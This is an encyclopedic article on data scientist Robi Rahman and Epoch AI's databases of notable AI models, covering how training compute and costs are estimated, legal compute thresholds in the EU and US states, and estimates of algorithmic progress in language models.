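# Robi Rahman and Epoch AI's data on notable models and training compute

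## Robi Rahman and the database of AI models

Robi Rahman is a data scientist who helped build Epoch AI's public databases of artificial intelligence (AI) models, chips and computing clusters. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks what goes into AI systems and how their performance changes over time. Rahman has a master's degree in data science from Harvard University and has contributed to the AI Index, Stanford University's regular survey of the field. He now works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI. MIRI's staff page, *Robi Rahman*, lists him as a senior data scientist without a start date, but he was publishing research there by mid-2026.

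The central quantity in the database of models is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is a different unit that measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

Forecasters care about training compute because it is the easiest to measure of the three drivers of progress in machine learning, which are compute, data and algorithms. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, called it a quantifiable proxy for progress and cited earlier studies that had linked models' capabilities to their scale. Compute can also be used to compare models that do different tasks. A translation test can't compare a Go program with a speech recogniser, but the operations used to train each can be counted. The proxy is imperfect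 because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same compute.

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same paper, explains that the team counted only the compute used in a model's final training run, because developers seldom report how much they used for experiments and abandoned attempts. Where a developer builds on an existing model, the total also includes the compute used to train that model. Fine-tuning, a later and usually smaller round of training for a particular purpose, has its own column.

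### From 123 systems to 3,545

Before 2022, there was very little evidence on how fast training compute was growing. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, looked at 15 systems and found a doubling every 3.4 months, which implies growth of more than tenfold a year. Three years later, in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added newer models to their chart and concluded that growth had almost stopped around the time they published, which implies less than one doubling in three years.

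Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems, the oldest from the early 1950s, and fitted trend lines to them. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months. They also identified a separate group of very large systems that began in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Training compute for this group started two to three orders of magnitude above the main trend and doubled about every ten months. On their account, the earlier studies had disagreed because each fitted one line to a small sample that mixed ordinary and very large systems.

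The paper's dataset turned out to be a more lasting contribution than its three-era account, which was more speculative and which the authors presented that way. They chose the members of the large-scale group by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold. The trend for that group rests on 16 systems, and the pre-2010 trend rests on 19 systems spread over 58 years.

Rahman did not co-write that paper. He is listed first on the announcement of the database's expansion, published on 25 October 2023. *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (Rahman, Sevilla Molina and colleagues, 2023) reported 240 new language models and 170 new compute estimates in six months. The longer version from Epoch AI reported a total of over 700 notable systems, with new or edited data for more than 400 of them. It also reported that training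 compute rose by nearly eight orders of magnitude between AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, and GPT-4 in 2023. By then The Economist, Time, Our World in Data, Anthropic and the Brookings Institution had all used the data.

For some years the database was a public spreadsheet. In June 2024 Epoch AI moved it to a dedicated hub on its website, which opened with over 800 notable models and a second set of more than 180 very large ones. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the documentation described only notable models until July 2025 and has since covered every model on record. The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Rahman co-wrote papers in 2024 and 2025 on training costs, algorithmic progress and AI supercomputers.

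That last number is not comparable with the earlier ones. According to the overview in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the full collection also includes models that staff came across while studying other topics, such as algorithmic progress or AI for biology. Part of the increase from 800 to 3,545 therefore comes from including these models.

### Which models count as notable

To enter the database at all, a model must have reliable documentation, must learn from data, and must actually have gone through training. Notability is a further flag. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model earns it by meeting any one of these conditions:

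- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, normally shown on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance of an equivalent level;
- notability at least as great as the above in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

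Epoch AI gives the citation threshold as 1,000 on its data page but as 5,000 in its more detailed documentation. The threshold in the 2022 paper was also 1,000, so the data page may be out of date.

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can waive this requirement, as they did for GraphCast, a weather model they accepted based on a comparison with other forecasting models on a weather database.

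Borderline cases show how the inclusion rules work. The database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines to learn with artificial neurons, although no single paper describes it. It excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of machine because that work did not involve training a model. It also excludes a paper on how scaling laws behave in board games, because the paper used small models, drew few citations and did not try to outperform existing systems.

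Two other categories depend only on training compute. Frontier models are those that ranked in the top ten when they were released, a threshold that rises as the field advances. Large-scale models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold that some regulators have adopted.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI's staff copy the figure, but much of the time they have to work it out themselves. *Estimation*, another chapter of Epoch AI's documentation, describes three methods for doing so.

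The one they prefer is to count the operations. A neural network consists of connections, each with a parameter, a number that training adjusts. To process one example, the network multiplies a value by the parameter at each connection and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per connection. This is the forward pass. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. Two operations forward and four backward make six per parameter per example, and so:

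training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

An epoch here is one complete pass through the training data. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their parts, and only those active parts count.

When a model is described well enough, the staff can calculate its compute layer by layer instead of using the shortcut formula. Their worked example is the model from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Summing its layers gives 3.1×10^8 FLOP per token for a forward pass. The developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying the two figures, and then multiplying by three to cover both the forward and backward passes, gives about 7.0×10^18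 FLOP. The formula, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, would give 9.6×10^18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables that turn words into numbers, which involves almost no arithmetic. The difference hardly matters for a trend that spans many orders of magnitude.

The second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they reached in practice. Utilization in large training runs is typically 30% to 50% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another.

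Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, a model from OpenAI that generates images. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one NVIDIA V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, and a V100 peaks at 125×10^12 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. With a utilization of 0.3 the sum runs:

2,500 V100-days × 86,400 seconds × 125×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

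OpenAI supplied only the first of these inputs. The staff assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company would probably have used them in 2020, and they based their assumed utilization on comparable runs. A utilization of 0.5 would give an answer of 1.35×10^22. Because the result depends on such assumptions, they prefer to count operations when they can. The assumed utilization has also varied over the years, and the team often used 10% in the 2022 work.

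For many recent commercial models neither method works, because the developer discloses neither the design nor the hardware. The third method infers compute from benchmark scores. The staff take models whose training compute they know, such as Meta's Llama 3, and fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. They then use the curves to estimate how much compute would usually produce the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed, and combine the estimates from many benchmarks. To check the curves, they hold some results back and see whether the fitted values still look reasonable. They can also use what outsiders know about the developer's computing resources.

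This only works if the model being estimated turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. A laboratory with better algorithms would reach the same score with less compute, and the method would overestimate how much it used. For leading language models of 2024, the staff restricted the comparison to models at least roughly as efficient as Llama 3. Using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores would also be circular, because the study would reproduce the curve they came from. Epoch AI tells researchers to leave them out of such studies and marks the estimation method in a separate field.

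### How far off an estimate can be

Each record has a confidence label. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Since June 2024 Epoch AI has defined these ranges as 90% confidence intervals, so the true value would fall outside the range for about one record in ten even if the labels were perfectly judged. A single label covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of the three.

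A record stays in the top category if the staff had to guess only the utilization, because the plausible range is narrow. MedBERT, a model for medical records, is in the middle category. Its developers said that they had trained it for a week on one V100, but they didn't state the numerical precision, which could change the estimate fourfold. GPT-4 is "Speculative" because the staff roughly estimated its hardware and length of training from second-hand reports.

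These ranges are wide. A factor of 30 is about five doublings, or two and a half years of growth at the 2010 to 2022 pace of one doubling every six months. An analyst can still fit a useful trend line through hundreds of models, provided the errors are not all in the same direction and do not grow over time. But the estimates are often too imprecise to show whether a particular model crossed a particular threshold.

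Errors also come from misreading, and Rahman corrected one in the discussion under Lyzhov's post. A participant had estimated the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind had trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI chips. The participant multiplied these figures by 420×10^12 FLOP/s and a utilization of 33%, and got 2×10^23 FLOP. Rahman replied that the right figure was 6×10^22: "You have mixed up TPU chips and TPU boards." A board carries several chips, and 420×10^12 FLOP/s is the speed of a board. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, lists 123×10^12 FLOP/s for a single chip of that generation, which brings the estimate to 5.9×10^22 FLOP.

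One wrong unit had inflated the estimate by a factor of more than three, enough to push it outside the range of a "Confident" record. A larger disagreement in the thread involved an earlier calculation from DeepMind's first blog post about AlphaStar, which had produced 2.4×10^24 FLOP, forty times Rahman's figure. The post gave 14 days and 16 TPUs for each agent, and the calculation was based on 600 agents each training for the full 14 days. The participant who was later corrected on the boards thought the agents had trained one after another within that time. The gap came mostly from how people read a sentence in the post, and nobody had made an arithmetical mistake. This is a good argument for Epoch AI's practice of attaching notes to individual entries on how the staff reached each estimate.

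### Gaps in the coverage

The database holds only 215 models from before 2010, compared with more than 3,300 since then, and staff found the early ones in textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. Coverage is best for language and vision models from 2018 onwards, with 1,801 and 536 entries, and is probably worse for more specialised fields such as audio generation. Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated search and through staff who follow the news. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but lesser ones can take months, so the most recent part of any chart tends to gain models later.

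The more serious problem is that the leading laboratories disclose so little. Epoch AI can record only what companies publish or let slip, which is sometimes as vague as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. Governments and forecasters most want to know about the largest commercial models, but the figures for some of these are among the least certain in the collection. The estimate for a 2019 academic model with a full technical appendix may be far better than the estimate for today's leading model.

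Trends among notable models describe systems that broke records, attracted citations or cost a lot to train, and may not hold for typical machine learning projects. The cost criterion selects for compute, the quantity under study, because expensive training runs are mostly those that use a lot of it. The cost threshold can also rise as the most expensive model gets more expensive. The data are therefore well suited to questions about the leading edge of the field, but are a poor guide to how much compute AI research uses as a whole. Because citations take time to build up, the staff have to rely more on their own judgement for recent papers, as the 2022 team acknowledged.

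### Views on governance

Bussmann's *60+ Possible Futures* (2023) includes a scenario called "Successful Treaty", in which world leaders cap the FLOP used in AI training far below what dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. Rahman commented that this was "impossible as written". He argued that the economic incentive to create AGI was too strong, and that progress in hardware and algorithms would eventually put it within reach of a machine slightly more powerful than a gaming laptop.

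His present employer proposes a similar agreement. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP, slightly above ImageGPT's training compute, and prohibit those above 10^24. Unlike Bussmann's scenario, the agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Rahman's 2026 papers, summarised in MIRI's *TGT's 2026 ICML Papers* (2026), cover how governments could enforce limits on training and check compliance.

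## What large models cost to train, and how many pass the legal thresholds

To estimate what a model cost to train, an analyst needs to know which chips the developer used, how long they ran and what they cost. Epoch AI's database already held much of the information on chips and running times. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) added the prices. Ben Cottier led the study and Rahman was its second author. Stanford's AI Index paid for it and had already published some of the estimates.

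The team began with the 796 notable models then on record and kept 276 that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Their main results use the 41 frontier (top-ten) models of these. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental prices, 142 in total, for 24 types of chip.

### Three ways to price a training run

A developer that buys chips still owns them when training ends, so the purchase price overstates the cost of the run. The team's preferred method counts only the value the chips lose during training, the amortized cost, and adds the electricity. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found that the performance per dollar of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. That is a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38, so a year-old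 chip is worth 1/1.38 of its original price, about 72%. The calculation has two steps:

start value per chip = purchase cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, and a chip initially loses value at a rate of about 32% per year (0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32).

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers and networking. Training starts one year after the chips became available and lasts 90 days. Each chip is then worth about $21,700, and the run takes 21.6 million chip-hours, or 2,466 chip-years:

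$21,700 × 2,466 × 0.32 = about $17 million

The developer paid $300 million for the hardware. The formula treats the hardware's loss of value as a straight line, though it is really a curve. The exact version gives $16.6 million, so the approximation changes the result little. The team used it because they could often work out a run's total chip-hours without knowing the number of chips and the training time separately.

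The team also had to estimate some purchase costs. Where they had only the price of a bare GPU, they multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Google had not sold its TPUs, so they had no market price. The team estimated their cost at about $5,000 a chip, the geometric mean of a low estimate based on manufacturing costs and a high one based on the prices of comparable GPUs.

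The second method multiplies chip-hours by what a cloud provider charged to rent the same chip. It is simpler, but its estimates are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues trusted them less for individual models because the largest developers usually own their chips or negotiate private terms.

The third method includes failed runs, experiments and salaries, which the first two leave out. The team applied it to four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final training run. To estimate staff costs, they counted the contributors named on each model's paper, then estimated what those people earned and how much of their time they spent on the model. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, hardware 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. The staff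 share is the least certain of these figures. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, but its paper listed 941 contributors, and the team thought they might have overestimated how much work many of them did.

### Growth of 2.4× a year

The amortized cost of training frontier models has grown by 2.4× a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. An estimate based on rental prices gave growth of 2.5× a year. GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the data, with an amortized cost of $40 million, and the hardware OpenAI used to train it would have cost $800 million to buy. The amortized cost is the better guide to the economics of training a model, and the purchase price is the better guide to how much capital a newcomer would need.

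The growth rate is more reliable than the individual cost estimates. An error that inflates every estimate by the same proportion doesn't affect the trend. The growth rate barely changed when the team varied the depreciation rate between 0.10 and 0.18, but excluding models trained on TPUs raised it to about 3× a year. The team considered its amortized cost estimate for a single model trained on GPUs accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

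They could check very few estimates against real bills. The training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million, while the preferred amortized method gave $700,000, which was much further off. The estimates for BLOOM, an open model built by a large research collaboration, matched the records better. Its grant and energy records suggest the final run cost about $1.2 million, which is between the two estimates for that model.

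### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4, released in March 2023, and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. A cost of $40 million growing 2.4 times a year for 3.8 years comes to $1.1 billion. The ends of the growth rate's confidence interval would give roughly $560 million and $2.3 billion, so the forecast could be far off even if the trend continued. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in April 2024 that a single training run would cost close to $1 billion that year.

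The best direct evidence since then is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch estimated that training took 246 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips and cost $490 million, compared with the roughly $300 million that the 2.4× trend would have predicted for that date. Its staff reached the same cost using rental prices of around $2 an hour and using depreciation and electricity. The chip-hours are uncertain because they come largely from xAI's vague public statements.

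The record cost of a training run then seems to have stalled. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 and about the level Grok 4 had set a year earlier.

Epoch AI's estimates of the growth rate, however, have risen. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, a separate note by Cottier and Rahman (2024), gave a rate equivalent to 2.8× a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard showed training costs growing by 3.5× a year. That is consistent with the dashboard's figures for training compute, which grows 5× a year, and performance per dollar, which grows about 1.5×, since dividing the first by the second gives 3.4×. But if costs grew 3.5× a year from GPT-4 onwards, the most expensive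 run would cost nearly $5 billion by the start of 2027, about ten times the largest published estimate. Either the costs of the most expensive models have grown more slowly than that, or the most expensive recent runs are missing from the data.

The second explanation is plausible because developers disclose so little, and the leading companies could afford such a run. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as Epoch AI reports. A billion-dollar run would use 2% of that. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

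*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending in stock market filings. Final runs took about 10% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI's 10% came to about $500 million across all its released models, so Amodei's prediction for 2024 was too early, at least for OpenAI.

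Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's research and development compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025, based on reporting by The Information. If the same 10% to 23% of that went to final training runs, all of the year's final runs together cost roughly $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, so a single run above $1 billion in 2026 would not be surprising. However, no published estimate for a named model had reached $1 billion by December 2026, so the forecast is plausible but unconfirmed.

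### A fixed line at 10^23 FLOP

Legislators have mostly set their thresholds in FLOP, which cost estimates can convert roughly to dollars. If Grok 4 cost $490 million and used about 5×10^26 FLOP, then 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million in 2025 and 10^25 about $10 million.

The top ten is a poor category for studying such rules because a legal threshold is fixed until someone changes it. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) therefore introduced a second dataset with a fixed entry threshold of 10^23 FLOP, citing the compute thresholds in a US executive order and the European Union's AI Act. The executive order, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Commission later adopted 10^23 as a rough test of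 whether a model counts as general-purpose.

To find the models, Rahman and colleagues checked the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 submissions on Papers With Code, a site that collected machine learning results, and every model there with at least a billion parameters. They also went through Stanford's lists of large models, popular downloads on Hugging Face, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous chatbots. To catch models that the English-language press had missed, they searched in 15 other languages and read the first 100 results for each keyword. Chinese searches on Baidu turned up many models they had not known about, but a search of the academic literature found no new ones.

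This produced 81 models, plus 86 more that might have passed the cutoff but whose developers had published too little to tell. The first to pass it were two Go programs from DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. The next were Google's chatbot Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020. (The post's opening summary gives 11 for 2020, which doesn't match the two in its main text.) Developers released 21 such models in 2022 and 42 in 2023. American organisations built 43 of the 81 and Chinese ones 19. The weights of 38 were free to download, but most of these were near the bottom of the range, below 10^24 FLOP.

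The post also predicted that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the prediction was off by only a few weeks.

### How the thresholds work in law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold that it considers comparable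 to those above it, and it can change the threshold without passing a new act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold.

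These laws count models slightly differently from Epoch AI. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every released variant separately would have a longer list.

### How many models will cross them

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected the number of notable models above each compute threshold. It first estimates the largest training run of each future year from how much developers invest in hardware, how much computing a dollar buys and how long training lasts. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, with a few close to it and many far below. Finally, it draws a year's worth of models from that distribution and counts how many exceed each threshold.

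The median scenario continues past trends, and the other two mark plausible extremes:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by start of 2027 | By start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The staff had first assumed a $300 billion cluster in the median scenario, but lowered that figure after finding that training all the projected models would take an unreasonable amount of electricity. The projection covers only notable models with a known compute estimate, which makes little difference near the frontier but a large one far below it. Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, four times as many as a year earlier, but only 156 of them were notable.

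*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It also uses Epoch AI's data on notable models, so any gaps in that data affect both forecasts.

Actual counts are much harder to find than projections. Epoch AI's list, last revised around mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that staff could not rule out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. Grok 4, which an undated Epoch AI overview names as the largest known training run, brings the total above 10^26 to three. The median projection was ten by the start of 2026.

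That does not show the projection was too high, because eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Others have estimates too close to 10^26 to tell whether they passed it. Staff inferred a figure of 6.4×10^25 for GPT-4.5 from its benchmark scores, but when they tested that method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too low by that much, the model is above 10^26. The list is also too old to test the figure of 30 for the start of 2027.

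### Compute as a proxy for risk

Even where training compute is a good proxy for capability, it may be a poor one for risk. AlphaGo Zero passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017 but could only play Go. A model below a threshold may also be more dangerous than one above it if its developer has better algorithms or uses more compute for reasoning when the model answers. The point about algorithms is also part of Rahman's objection to a treaty that capped only FLOP.

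The main reply is that compute can be estimated before training begins, because a developer that has planned a run knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. This makes compute useful for deciding which developers must carry out safety tests and report to regulators before release. Being able to estimate compute early is a much weaker reason to assume that every model below the threshold is safe, which is presumably why the EU act lets the Commission designate smaller models.

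A fixed threshold also becomes harder to administer as the field grows. If the median projection is right, a threshold that covered one model in early 2025 will cover more than 200 by 2030, and regulators will need either far more staff or a higher threshold. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP more capable each year. How far regulators could safely raise it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the estimates Epoch AI cites range from 1.8× to 5.3× a year.

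## How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a given performance fell between 2012 and 2023. Rahman was the fifth of nine authors. The paper covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out improvements applied after it, such as better fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step.

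### Perplexity and the data

The team measured performance by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Perplexity is e^L, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 does about as well as a guess among 20 equally likely tokens.

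The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Researchers had reported results on them for years, so the team could compare the recurrent networks of 2012 with the transformers of 2023. The team gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had the perplexity, date, parameter count and dataset size for 231. The main analysis used at most three models from any paper, which removed about 50 of these.

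### The fitted scaling law

The starting point was an equation that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and finite data. A and B set the size of those errors, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

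Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms work like extra parameters and extra data:

effective parameters = N × e^(α′ × (Y − Y₀))

effective data = D × e^(β′ × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates of improvement. With these quantities in place of N and D, the equation predicts a lower loss for a later model with the same resources. The team tried around 90 versions of the equation, testing each on models left out of the fit. In the version they chose, they set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. This version explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

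The halving time follows from the fitted numbers. The data exponent β was 0.040, and better algorithms shrank the data term by 0.036 a year (in logarithms). The data needed for a given loss therefore halved every (0.040 ÷ 0.036) × ln 2 = 0.77 years. The same calculation for parameters, with 0.068 and 0.004, gives 11.8 years. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates add:

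1 ÷ (1/0.77 + 1/11.8) = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The apparent dominance of data efficiency means little, because neither yearly rate was statistically significant by itself. When one estimate rose, the other fell, and only their combined effect on compute was stable.

That interval understates the uncertainty even in the combined figure. The ten best versions of the equation together gave 7.8 months, with a range of 1.5 to 17.6. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Ho and colleagues kept the estimate of about 8 months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to an improvement of 1.5× to 64× a year.

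### How much came from scale

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, though Ho and colleagues did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, accounting for a little under two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit between scale and algorithms. The method averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement between pairs of models, and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The algorithmic share fell over time, from about 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 one to 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. They favored the explanation that spending on compute had accelerated, since they saw no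 slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer appeared.

The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The team also estimated the value of Chinchilla scaling, DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. OpenAI had earlier recommended larger models trained on relatively little data, and GPT-3 had only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Correcting the balance cut compute by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 for one the size of PaLM, a much larger Google model. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the paper, equates these savings to 8 to 16 months of progress.

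### What effective compute means

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If the compute required halves every 8 months, algorithms contribute 2^(12/8), or about 2.8× a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Together:

5 × 2.8 = about 14× a year

If a leading developer trains its next model a year after its last, the new model should then predict text as well as one trained with the old methods and 14 times the last run's compute. The ends of the original confidence interval would give about 9 and 32 times.

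In the 2024 fit, loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of compute, so 14 times the effective compute lowers loss by about 12%. That does not make the new model 14 times as capable, and the drop in loss does not measure how much the model improves at coding or reasoning. The 14-fold figure also multiplies an algorithmic trend from 2012 to 2023 by a compute trend that starts in 2020, and it assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

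### Old benchmarks and a biased sample

Predicting Wikipedia articles is a narrow test, and the papers did not all run it the same way. Newer models can also read longer stretches of text, which lowers perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimated that this effect could be 10% to 60% as large as the algorithmic gain they measured. They argued that changes in testing procedure were unlikely to explain the whole result, because a year of algorithmic progress cut perplexity by about 10%.

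A later Epoch AI paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), replaced the old tests with a single capability scale that combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The team estimated the effect of compute alone from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same training recipe. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of log compute. At fixed compute, the frontier rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6× a year (e^(0.297/0.168)). Using Llama 2 alone gives 4× and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, and the team could not explain the difference.

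Using only models trained with the same recipe addresses a problem throughout the 2024 study. Compute and algorithms improved together, so a statistical fit can easily attribute gains from one to the other. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed how this could bias the result. The 2024 equation treats all developers in a given year as equally efficient, but some have better methods than others and choose their training budgets accordingly. The fit understates algorithmic progress if developers with better methods also use more data, and overstates it if their methods let them use less.

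Whitfill suspected that the 2024 fit overstated the rate of progress because controlled experiments put the data exponent at about 0.37, nine times the fit's 0.040. With a low exponent, the fit attributes less of the improvement to extra data and more to the passage of time. Correcting the exponent alone would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument. The 2024 team had noticed the same gap and attributed it to the range of their data, because most of their models fell in a region where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't address differences between developers.

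### Gains that appear only at scale

Experiments can separate the effect of algorithms from that of scale more cleanly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. A modern transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent design that transformers replaced, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

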